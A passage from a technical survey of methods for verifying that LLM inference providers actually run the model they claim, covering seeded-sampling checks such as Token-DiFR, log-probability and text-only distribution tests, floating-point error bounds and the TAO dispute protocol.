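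A provider could save money by exploiting this gap. Karvonen and colleagues argue otherwise, because anyone who generates text with a degraded model must still run the correct model to make the fingerprint, and so pays the cost they wanted to avoid. But by then the provider has the finished text and can use prefill, as the verifier does. If prefill is three to five times as fast as decoding, a provider whose small model costs a tenth as much as the large one could generate with the small model, replay the result through the large one, and pay between 30% and 43% of the honest cost. It would also have to keep the large model loaded on some GPUs, but on far fewer than it would need to generate with that model.

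Jaghouar and colleagues anticipated this cheat in INTELLECT-2. Their verifier also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token in the text. When the large model generated the text, these probabilities cluster near 1 and become rarer towards 0. When a smaller model generated it, a second cluster appears near 0, made up of tokens that the large model would rarely have chosen. The check catches a small model less easily if it usually chooses the same tokens as the large one, because its text then contains few of these unlikely tokens.

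Longer texts take more compute to generate, so a contributor might cut them short by inserting the token that marks the end. To catch this, the verifier also required the text either to reach the maximum length or to end with this token at a point where the large model gave it a probability above 0.1. A contributor could still stop early wherever the end token passed that threshold. The rule can also reject honest work, because a model that samples at random will sometimes draw the end token when its probability is only 0.05.

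Both checks test whether the tokens look like ones the model could have chosen. When it launched SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect acknowledged that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling or arbitrary text fed through the model. TOPLOC v2 therefore makes the random numbers behind each choice reproducible, so a verifier can work out which token the model should have picked.

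## Checking tokens against a shared random seed

A computer's random choices usually come from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a verifier that knows the provider's seed can repeat the random part of every token choice exactly. An honest provider's tokens can then differ from the verifier's only because of small numerical differences in the logits. The verifier checks the text itself, so the provider doesn't have to record or send anything else. Unlike a fingerprint of hidden states, this check also covers how the provider picked the tokens.

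Two runs with the same seed can still produce different tokens. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs with a fixed seed matched an earlier run token for token. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. Among the points where answers shared the same beginning, about 5% had two different continuations and 0.2% had more. On the team's own vLLM server, answers from Llama-3.1-8B diverged at only 0.2% of points. The verifier therefore still needs prefill replay and a tolerance for mismatched tokens.

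### Gumbel-Max sampling

Many inference engines, including vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-Max trick because it runs efficiently on GPUs. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1 and turns it into a noise value gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ). Such values follow the Gumbel distribution, and about 97% of them lie between −1.5 and 4. The sampler then picks the token with the largest noisy logit,

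ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature.

This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose every token has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, with an average rate of wᵢ = e^(ℓᵢ/T). The chance that token *i*'s clock rings first is wᵢ divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. A clock with this rate rings at time −ln(uᵢ)/wᵢ. The negative logarithm of that time is ln wᵢ − ln(−ln uᵢ), or ℓᵢ/T + gᵢ, and multiplying by T gives the noisy logit. Since an earlier time has a larger negative logarithm, the first clock to ring belongs to the token with the largest noisy logit.

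Servers usually remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k filtering keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

### The Token-DiFR score

Karvonen and colleagues built a check called Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference") on this sampler. The verifier replays the text, computes its own logits at every position, regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token t̂ with the highest noisy logit. If the provider's claimed token is t*, the score for that position is

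min[(ℓ(t̂) + T·g(t̂)) − (ℓ(t*) + T·g(t*)), Δ],

where Δ is a fixed maximum. The score is zero when the two tokens match. Otherwise, it measures how far the claimed token was from winning.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier's logits for two candidates are 10.00 and 9.70. The seed gives them noise values of 0.20 and 0.48, so the noisy logits are 10.20 and 10.18, and the verifier would pick the first token. A provider that picked the second gets a score of 0.02. It could easily be honest, because it would pick that token if its own logit for it were just 0.03 higher than the verifier's. That difference is about half a bf16 rounding step for numbers of this size.

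Suppose the seed had given noise values of 3.00 and 0.30 instead. The noisy logits would be 13.00 and 10.00, and choosing the second token would score 3. An honest provider would choose that token only if floating-point differences changed the gap between the two logits by the equivalent of 48 rounding steps. Without the seed, a verifier could not distinguish this case from the previous one, because the provider chose the same token from the same logits. If these were the only candidates, that token had a 43% probability in both cases.

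The temperature multiplies the noise and not the logits, so scores from different temperatures are on the same scale. A claimed token that the verifier's own top-k or top-p filter would have removed gets the maximum score. Scores need a maximum because a few honest tokens score very high. In the honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B on matching H200 GPUs, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12, but about one in 10,000 scored above 1.93 and one in 100,000 above 4.28. A single large score is therefore weak evidence, so the verifier averages over many tokens.

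### Other ways of sampling

Some software, including Hugging Face's model library and Ollama, a program for running models locally, uses the inverse probability transform instead. This method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws one random number u and picks the token whose interval contains it. Tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have the intervals 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1. If u is 0.79, the sampler picks the second token. A small numerical difference could move the boundary at 0.8 below 0.79, and the sampler would then pick the third token, but it could not make the sampler pick the first, even though that is the most probable.

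For this sampler, Rinberg et al. and Karvonen et al. centre a narrow bell curve on u and score the claimed token by the logarithm of the area under the curve within that token's interval. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the third token in the example gets 16% of the area and the first gets almost none. For samplers without a convenient formula, Karvonen et al. suggest adding random noise to the logits, rerunning the sampler about 1,000 times and counting how often it picks the claimed token.

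The verifier has to use random numbers exactly as the provider does. When filtering leaves only one candidate token, Ollama takes it without drawing a random number. A verifier that drew one anyway would use the wrong random numbers for later tokens and would find mismatches in honestly generated text. Computing each position's random number from the seed and the position avoids this problem.

### How many tokens detection takes

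Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in nine configurations each. The reference configuration ran in vLLM on an H200 GPU with bf16 weights and a temperature of 1. Four honest variants used other GPUs, split the model across four GPUs or ran it in Hugging Face's software. Four dishonest variants each changed one thing: 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or a different seed. The models generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts in every configuration. The team reports about a million tokens per configuration, but its tables list 0.4 to 0.8 million.

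The provider and verifier picked the same token more than 98% of the time in most honest runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B varied more, matching at 99.9% of positions on identical hardware and software, 97% when the provider used a single A100, and 95% when the provider used Hugging Face's software. The dishonest runs also matched at most positions. Across the three models, the match rate was 92–93% with 4-bit weights and 96–97% with the FP8 cache. Even with the wrong seed, it was 76–85%, because at most positions one token is so probable that the noise rarely changes the choice.

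Only the few positions where the tokens differ give the verifier evidence against the provider, so Token-DiFR needs hundreds or thousands of tokens. Activation-DiFR needs only a handful because it compares hidden states at every position. The table shows AUCs at false positive rates below 1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
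|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's main result is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. This is the ordinary AUC, which includes thresholds that would reject many honest providers. At false positive rates below 1%, the AUC for 300 tokens is 0.977, so a verifier should use closer to 1,000 tokens to keep false alarms rare. Detecting the FP8 cache reliably typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. Many single answers are shorter than that, so the check can usually show that a provider's service is degraded but not that a particular answer was.

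### Small shifts and rare bugs

The check never detected a temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from several GPU setups. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 changes each noisy logit by only a tenth of its noise value, so it usually changes the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied. Leaving aside tokens that the filters would have removed, only one token in 1,000 scored above 0.21 in the run at 1.1. In an honest run on an A100, one in 100 scored above 0.61, so by this measure the honest provider with different hardware looked worse than the dishonest one.

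Rare bugs caused a similar problem. The team simulated a faulty sampler that ignored the logits at 1% of positions and picked at random from the k most probable tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, Token-DiFR detected the bug for both k = 32 and k = 2. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and mixed hardware, it did worse at k = 32 than a simpler check that uses no seed, and at k = 2 it failed to detect the bug. Averaging over all tokens dilutes large errors at a few positions with the small errors that honest inference produces at many others.

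For k = 2, the team fixed this by changing how it combined the scores. It set every score below the 99.99th percentile of honest scores to zero, capped the most extreme ones and averaged the results. With 10,000 tokens, the AUC at a false positive rate of 1% rose to 1.0. The gain probably comes largely from tokens that the verifier's filters would have removed. The faulty sampler picked about 31 such tokens per 10,000 (0.31%), compared with at most 12 (0.12%) in honest vLLM runs.

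Karvonen and colleagues demonstrate this repair only for the k = 2 bug. It might also work for the temperature shift, which produced such tokens 0.40% of the time. They detected the temperature shift with a few thousand tokens by using the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software as the provider. They recommend computing several summaries of the same scores, because an average suits errors that affect every token slightly, while a summary of the extremes suits errors that affect a few tokens badly.

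### Averages are easier to match

The simpler check in these tests was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability that the verifier's model gives to the claimed token. Computing it requires the model's weights but not the seed. If the provider samples from a different distribution, its text will usually contain more tokens with low p, which raises the average. Cross-entropy detected the temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR missed, because a higher temperature consistently raises the average. To detect changes such as quantization, it needed roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR.

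A provider can defeat the cross-entropy check by adjusting the temperature. In Karvonen and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B, average cross-entropy was 0.38 for honest text and 0.40 for text from the 4-bit version. Lowering the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89 made it favour probable tokens, which reduced its average to 0.37. In the team's main test of this attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy detected the quantization barely better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected it. On Qwen3-8B, the attack slightly raised the average Token-DiFR score, from 0.05 to 0.06, compared with nearly zero for honest runs.

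The provider can match an average by adjusting one setting that moves it up or down, even if individual positions still have errors, as long as those errors cancel out. A shared seed sets a separate target at every position. To know which token the seed selects, the provider needs logits accurate enough to decide between the leading candidates, and the dependable way to get them is to run the claimed model. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because it moves the provider's noisy logits further from the verifier's.

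Average cross-entropy also depends on the text. It is low for a list of consecutive numbers and high for a list of random numbers, even if the right model generated both. A verifier has to allow for this variation or compare answers to similar prompts.

### Records of log-probabilities

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check that the company Inference.net built for its network of GPUs owned by outsiders. For every generated token, the provider sends the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates, which take about 25 to 31 bytes after compression. The verifier picks ten positions at random, recomputes the log-probabilities there and keeps the candidates that appear in both lists. It then pools the values from all ten positions and compares the provider's set with its own using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest difference between the two sets in the share of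 values below any given threshold, and converts that difference into a p-value.

LOGIC accepts a provider if the p-value is at least 0.95. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B, honest runs on two GPU types gave p-values above 0.999, an FP8 version of the model gave about 0.15, and a model with one billion parameters gave about 0.006. The cut-off can be this high because the test compares two computations of the same numbers, which are almost identical when the provider is honest. Two independent samples from the same distribution would fall below 0.95 about 95% of the time. Because the two sets are not independent, the p-value is not an error rate, and the right cut-off depends on how noisy honest runs are.

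Singh argues that LOGIC catches a provider that processes the prompt with the claimed model and generates the answer with a cheaper one. This is true if the provider sends the cheaper model's log-probabilities. But the provider would pass if it ran the finished answer through the claimed model and sent those log-probabilities instead. The same method would also defeat a fingerprint of hidden states.

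### Tests on the text alone

Many services return neither log-probabilities nor reproducible random choices. A customer can still collect many answers and test whether they come from the same distribution as answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. They add the average similarity between pairs of trusted answers to the average between pairs of the provider's answers, then subtract twice the average between pairs with one answer from each source. The result, a form of the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero on average if both sources have the same distribution.

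With 25 prompts and about ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. The changes tested included quantization and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-generated. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from those weights than a different language model would have been.

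*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results with the same method. For smaller models, the method's power to detect quantization stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the power of a test that rejects 5% of providers at random. Both studies used completions of up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1, so the difference presumably comes from the models, the prompts or the number of samples. The later study also found large distances between copies of the same model when one came from a reputable provider, so an ordinary difference in serving software can look like a substitution.

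Sending the same prompt many times also makes an audit easy to recognize. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the provider each of 100 ordinary user prompts only once and use a trusted model to generate 100 answers to each. They score every answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks in the trusted model's predictions, then find where the provider's score falls among the 100 trusted scores. If the models are the same, the provider's score is equally likely to fall at any position, so the positions should be spread evenly over many prompts.

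A provider might substitute the model on only some requests, so Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of substituted requests from none to all. This average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for three models with 4-bit weights. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.05, no better than rejecting at random. The provider supplied 100 answers of up to 30 tokens each, at most 3,000 tokens in total, and the verifier had to generate up to 300,000 more for comparison. Token-DiFR needs a similar number of provider tokens to detect 8-bit changes, but the verifier only has to replay them.

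Tests on text are also sensitive to formatting. When Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral on a Hugging Face service with their own copy, Gao's test detected a difference every time. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, Gao's test detected a difference 21% of the time. The rate for their own test stayed below 20% throughout.

Two later methods apply the same idea to different data. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token and average the log-probabilities the service returns for it. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Their method can show that a service has changed, but not whether it originally matched the provider's claim. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy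 to a model's choice of tools instead of its words.

### Spot checks at temperature zero

A seeded check on ordinary requests needs the provider's cooperation. The customer must be able to set the seed for each request, and the verifier must know exactly how the provider's software turns that seed into noise. vLLM already lets users set a seed, and its sampling code is public. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open-weight models adopt the same sampling procedure, or at least offer a standard one for verification.

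At temperature zero, no seed is needed because the noise is multiplied by zero. The score becomes the difference between the verifier's highest logit and its logit for the claimed token. In November 2025, the team used this score to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about half a million tokens from each. Groq's score was between those of the team's own bf16 copy and its copy with an FP8 cache, which is consistent with the near-bf16 precision Groq advertised. Silicon Flow advertised FP8, and its score was close to that of an FP8 copy.

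Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. The team found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that the provider's configuration differs from the verifier's, but not that the model is worse or the provider is dishonest.

Greedy decoding tests only whether the most probable token is right at each position. Gao and colleagues point out that this reveals little about the rest of the distribution, which matters to users who sample at higher temperatures. A dishonest provider could also serve the correct model whenever a request sets the temperature to zero and a cheaper one otherwise. Spot checks at temperature zero are good at finding honest mistakes, such as a wrong prompt template, but a dishonest provider that expects them can pass easily.

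Any check that a provider can recognize has this weakness. Rinberg and colleagues assume instead that a trusted system logs all traffic and that, as in INTELLECT-2, the provider can't predict which answers the verifier will check. They also assume that the provider doesn't control the seed. If it did, it could try many seeds and keep the answer it preferred, and every token would still pass.

Even with random selection, a provider that degrades only some requests is hard to detect from an average over all of them. If it degrades a tenth of its requests, the average shifts by only a tenth as much as it would if every request were degraded. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the verifier needs about a hundred times as many tokens to detect the shift. The verifier can instead score each request separately. *IMMACULATE* (2026) sets a threshold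 that only one honest request in 100,000 exceeds. At least 1.3% of requests to quantized models exceeded it, as did more than 40% of requests to a substituted model. At the 1.3% rate, if a provider quantized a tenth of its requests, an audit of 10,000 requests would flag about 13, compared with 0.1 expected from an honest provider.

### Speculative decoding

Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass. This is often two to three times as fast as generating tokens one by one. In the standard algorithm, the large model accepts proposed tokens until it rejects one, which it replaces with a sample from an adjusted distribution. If it accepts them all, it adds one more token of its own. The output has the same distribution as ordinary sampling, but the algorithm uses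 its random numbers differently, so a verifier that assumed ordinary Gumbel-Max sampling would find mismatches throughout an honestly generated answer.

Rinberg and colleagues describe a stricter version of speculative decoding that accepts a proposed token only if the large model would have picked the same one. Its output should pass an ordinary seeded check, since the draft model affects only the speed. A provider can defeat fingerprints by writing an answer with a small model and replaying it through the large one. To pass a seeded check, though, the provider would have to find the first token that the large model would not have picked, replace it, continue from there and repeat. This procedure is speculative decoding, and it produces the same answer the large model would have given.

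For the standard speculative decoding algorithm, Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token. The verifier would replay the text through both models and calculate how likely each token was, given its recorded type and the seed. The record is another claim the provider could falsify, and every variant of the algorithm would need its own check. Some variants also accept any proposal to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, so many positions have more than one valid token. Neither team tested any of this, partly because the version of vLLM they used did not support speculative decoding. Their detection results apply only to servers that generate one token at a time with a single model.

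## Error bounds for single operations

Most of the checks described so far take their tolerances from measurements of honest runs. A tolerance can also be derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, which limit how far rounding can move a result, whatever order the hardware adds in. Such a bound requires no measurements and applies to any hardware that follows those rules, even if untested. It is useful for a single operator, such as a matrix multiplication or softmax, but not for a whole model.

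### Bounds for a sum

When a computer adds two floating-point numbers x and y, it stores (x + y)(1 + δ), where the relative rounding error δ lies between −u and u. The unit roundoff u is half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent. It is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in fp32 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) in bf16.

Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, and each addition multiplies everything in that partial sum by another factor of the form 1 + δ. Whatever the order, no term picks up more than n − 1 of these factors. A product of k such factors differs from 1 by at most

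γₖ = ku / (1 − ku),

as long as ku is less than 1. The computed sum ŝ therefore stays close to the exact sum s:

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

For 4,096 terms in fp32, γ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the error is at most 0.024% of the sum of the absolute values. If the absolute values add up to 1,000 but the terms mostly cancel to a sum of 1, the bound allows an error of 0.24.

This deterministic bound covers the case where every rounding error has the maximum size and the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of additions. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, use a probabilistic bound that replaces γₖ with

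exp(λ√k·u + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1,

which is about λ√k·u when u is small. A larger λ gives a wider bound that fails less often. With their choice of λ = 4, the bound for 4,096 terms in fp32 is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a sixteenth of the deterministic one.

Yao and colleagues use the formula 1 − 2e^(−λ²/2) to put the probability that this bound holds at 99.93% or more. That formula covers one product of rounding factors, but a sum has a different product for each term. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, puts the failure probability for a whole sum of n terms at no more than about 2n·e^(−λ²/2). For λ = 4 and 4,096 terms this comes to 2.7, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising λ to 5.7 restores the 99.93% and widens the bound only to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. An operator also returns many numbers, all of which have to pass. Under the formula Shi uses for this, a λ of about 7.7 keeps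 the chance of any false alarm among a million outputs below one in a million.

The assumption of independent errors matters more than the exact λ. Shi multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3/512, which bf16 rounds up by 1/512, and adds the products. Every product has the same rounding error, so the sum is off by exactly 8. Assuming independent errors gives a bound of 1.42, so a check that uses it rejects this correct computation every time. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) reports a probabilistic bound that was about a hundred times tighter than the deterministic one for terms of mixed sign, but stopped holding beyond about a million terms when they all had the same sign. Most sums in a language model are far shorter, but softmax adds one positive number for every earlier token, so it would reach that length with a context of a million tokens.

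### Why kernels accumulate in higher precision

The deterministic formula fails if the same 4,096 terms are added in bf16. Here ku is 4,095/256, or about 16, so γ is 16/(1 − 16), or about −1.07, and a negative number cannot bound the size of an error. The formula requires ku to be less than 1, so in bf16 it covers sums of at most 256 terms. Shi uses a variant with the factor e^(nu), which stays finite for any length, but for this sum the factor is e¹⁶, or about nine million. Even the probabilistic bound with λ = 4 allows an error of 1.9 times the sum of the absolute values, so a provider could return zero for every such sum and pass.

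If a program adds 4,096 ones in bf16, one after another, the total stops at 256 because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. This effect, in which a large running total absorbs small terms, is called swamping. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang et al., 2025) lists swamping and overflow among the reasons why low-precision models still accumulate sums in wider formats. In fp32, a running total of ones stops growing only at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

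This is why kernels usually keep the running total in fp32. Rounding the total to bf16 once at the end can change it by up to 0.4%, which is usually far more than the error from the fp32 additions.

### From one operator to a whole network

Each operator passes the error in its output to the next operator, and a worst-case analysis has to assume that every operator amplifies that error as much as possible. As Budzinskiy and colleagues explain, the bound for a transformer therefore grows with depth as the product of the bounds for its blocks. A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks, two in each layer. If each block could at most double an error, the bound for the whole model would be 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, times the initial error. An initial rounding error of 10⁻⁷ would then justify a tolerance of more than a trillion, which any output would pass.

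In practice, errors do not increase systematically with depth. Yao and colleagues ran two language models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B) and an image classifier (ResNet-152) on different GPUs and measured the average difference at every operator. It was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, with some local spikes.

TAO, the protocol by Yao and colleagues, therefore checks each operator separately, without carrying a bound from one to the next. It takes the operator's exact inputs and checks whether rounding inside that operator could explain the provider's output.

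Many operators have several steps, and TAO does follow errors from step to step within an operator. Softmax, for example, subtracts the largest score from every score, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides. If a score is 20 and the largest is 30, TAO bounds the subtraction error by u × (20 + 30). This changes the exponential by a relative error of up to 50u, and the exponential function itself adds another 2u, which makes about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ in fp32. Similar rules cover the sum and the division. Yao and colleagues wrote such rules for about 36 operators. The rules leave out products of two small errors and the rounding in the bound's own calculation, both of which are normally tiny in fp32.

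### How TAO settles a dispute

TAO is an optimistic protocol, meaning it accepts a result unless someone objects in time. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it alongside other optimistic protocols for machine learning, such as Verde and OPML, which also narrow a dispute to a small piece of the computation. In TAO, unlike the others, two honest parties may disagree slightly at every step.

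Before any inference, the model's owner commits to the weights with a Merkle tree. The owner hashes every weight tensor, then hashes the hashes in groups until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any weight would change the root, and a short list of hashes can prove that a particular tensor belongs to the tree. A second tree covers the model's graph, which lists every operator with its settings and inputs. The owner also commits to thresholds for each operator, calibrated on several types of GPU.

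The provider then runs the model and posts a hash that covers both roots, the input, the output and a description of the hardware and software. The hash only stops the provider from changing its answer later, so other machines don't need to reproduce it. A coordinator, which keeps the records and holds deposits, pays the provider if nobody objects before the challenge window closes.

During that window, any verifier can rerun the request and become a challenger if its result differs from the provider's by more than the calibrated thresholds. The provider then cuts the graph into several consecutive slices and commits to each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger reruns the slices and names the first one whose output differs by more than the thresholds. The two repeat this process on that slice until a single operator remains. If either side misses a deadline, it loses the round.

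When the challenger names the first bad slice, it accepts the outputs of all earlier slices, which are the inputs of the named slice. When the dispute reaches a single operator, both sides therefore agree on its inputs and disagree only about its output. The tested models had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators, and halving the disputed part each round took 11 to 13 rounds. In tests on BERT-large, cutting it into 12 or more slices each round took about three rounds.

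TAO makes the final decision in one of two ways. If the provider's output differs from the challenger's reference result by more than the theoretical bound, the challenger demands a proof that every number in the output is within the bound. The coordinator checks the proof, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot supply a valid one. If the output is within the bound, the challenger can call on a committee instead. Each member reruns the operator and compares the result with the calibrated thresholds, and the majority decides.

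The theoretical check doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but it is loose. For Qwen3-8B, most of the bounds were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², while the observed differences between GPUs were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The check catches a swapped model or undeclared quantization, while subtler changes need the committee. (In *EigenAI* (2026), a committee also settles disputes, but its members vote on whether their outputs match the provider's byte for byte, so they must all reproduce the provider's hardware and software setup.)

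Yao and colleagues call the theoretical bound sound, meaning that it never rejects an honest result. Only the deterministic version guarantees this, but they chose the probabilistic version because the deterministic one leaves much more room for tampering.

The tests with Qwen3-8B covered the prediction of a single next token. For longer texts, the proposed method would have the two sides first find the earliest wrong step and then search within it. Finding that step by repeated halving would add about ten rounds for a 1,000-token answer. The provider would also commit in advance to a rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens, so that honest machines make the same choice.

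### A penalty that deters cheating

Verifiers rerun only a fraction of requests, so a provider that cheats usually gets away with it. TAO relies on a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. Let R be the payment for a request, C the cost of running the claimed model, C′ the cost of running a cheaper one, and S the penalty. Let d be the probability that TAO catches and penalizes a cheating provider, and f the probability that it penalizes an honest one by mistake. On average, an honest provider earns

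R − C − fS,

and a provider that uses the cheaper model earns

R − C′ − dS.

Honesty pays better when the first amount is larger than the second. Cancelling R and collecting the terms with S gives

S > (C − C′) / (d − f).

The penalty must exceed the saving from cheating divided by d − f, where d is the probability of penalizing a provider for a request on which it cheated and f is the probability of penalizing it for an honest one. If verifiers check 5% of requests and catch 99.9% of the cheating in those they check, d is 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.04995. If f is 0.001 and cheating saves 1 unit of cost, the penalty must be more than 1/0.04895, or about 20.4 units.

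Without false positives, the penalty would have to exceed 20.0, so a false positive rate of 0.1% makes little difference. The effect grows quickly as f approaches d. At f = 0.04 the penalty must exceed 100, and once f reaches d, no penalty works, because an honest provider would be penalized as often as a dishonest one. If f is a false positive rate in the usual sense, the formula is slightly too strict, because it applies f to every request, although an honest provider can lose a dispute only when someone checks its work. Applying f to only 5% of requests lowers the minimum penalty in the example to about 20.04.

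The payment must also cover the penalties that honest providers incur through mistakes. With a penalty of 20.4 and f = 0.001, these add an average of 0.02 to the cost of each request.

Part of the 5% may come from volunteers who hope to win a share of the penalty. But if nearly all providers are honest, volunteers pay for reruns and rarely win anything, and they lose a deposit if they challenge an honest result. TAO therefore adds random audits, funded by user fees. The penalty must also be large enough to cover a successful challenger's costs and pay the committee, and the provider must deposit at least that much in advance.

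The calculation concerns a provider that runs a cheaper model. For a provider that instead tampers with the numbers to stay within the thresholds, Yao and colleagues assume, based on their attack experiments, that the effort costs far more than the payment.

### What TAO costs

Under TAO, the provider uses software settings that make each machine's results repeatable. On Qwen3-8B, these settings added 0.3% to latency over 100 test inputs in a comparison of two fp32 runs. Switching from bf16 to fp32 could increase latency by far more than 0.3%, because it would double the memory needed for the weights, and decoding speed depends mostly on reading them.

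The challenger's computation during a dispute ranged from 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes across the four models tested, and from 0.46 to 1.00 for Qwen3-8B. Halving the graph each round should give a total near one, because the challenger reruns half of it in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The figure varies because some operators require much more computation than others. The challenger also has to run the whole model once before the dispute to notice that something is wrong.

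Yao and colleagues' prototype used a test network of the Ethereum blockchain as the coordinator. Posting a result took about 226,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and a full dispute took about two million. A simple payment on Ethereum takes 21,000, so even an undisputed result costs about as much as eleven payments. For a single short answer, this fee could easily exceed the cost of the inference. A trusted company could keep the records instead of a blockchain.

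### Bounds for 16-bit operators

Shi's numoracle, a tool for testing GPU kernels, suggests how to extend such bounds to the 16-bit formats that most providers use. It checks whether a correct kernel could have produced a given output. The tester writes a short reference program that specifies where the kernel rounds and to which format, but not the order of the additions. The tool runs this program in 64-bit precision and computes a permitted range for every number in the output.

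The tool treats the last rounding separately. Suppose that the exact result is 1.990 and the errors before the last rounding are negligible. The neighbouring bf16 values are 1.984375 and 1.9921875, and a correct kernel must return 1.9921875 because it is closer. A kernel that wrongly truncates would return 1.984375. An ordinary bound of the unit roundoff u times the result would allow an error of 0.0078 and accept either value. The tool instead works out which bf16 values a correct kernel could return, and here it accepts only 1.9921875.

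Shi tested 13 operators from three software libraries on two types of GPU. The tool raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each GPU. It detected 116 of 124 deliberately introduced faults, while four commonly used fixed tolerances detected 59 to 83. Checking the outputs typically took about 83 times as long as running the kernel. This would be far too slow for every operator in a model, but a protocol like TAO needs to check only the disputed operator.

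Shi measured tensor cores on both GPUs and found that they cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, which moves every result towards zero. The errors then don't average out and the probabilistic bound doesn't apply, so the tool uses a worst-case bound for these sums. TAO avoids the problem by turning off TF32, a mode in which tensor cores process fp32 data at reduced precision.

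### Random checks for attention

Checking one operator against its error bound still requires recomputing it, but a verifier can test the results of some operators with much less work. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to attention in a system called VeriAttn. An untrusted GPU computes the attention, and a program on the provider's own server checks the results. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the CPU that even the server's owner cannot tamper with.

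Attention gives each earlier token a score and takes the exponential of every score. It uses these exponentials as weights to sum the tokens' value vectors, then divides by the total weight. If the matrix E holds the weights and V the value vectors, the GPU computes the weighted sums, before the division, as the product U = EV.

To check a claimed result Û, the program draws a secret vector w of random numbers from a normal distribution and compares E(Vw) with Ûw. Each side is a single column of numbers, and the program never has to compute the full product EV. Rusins Freivalds published the original form of this test in 1977 for exact numbers, where the two sides must be equal. VeriAttn uses floating-point numbers, so it accepts differences up to a tolerance.

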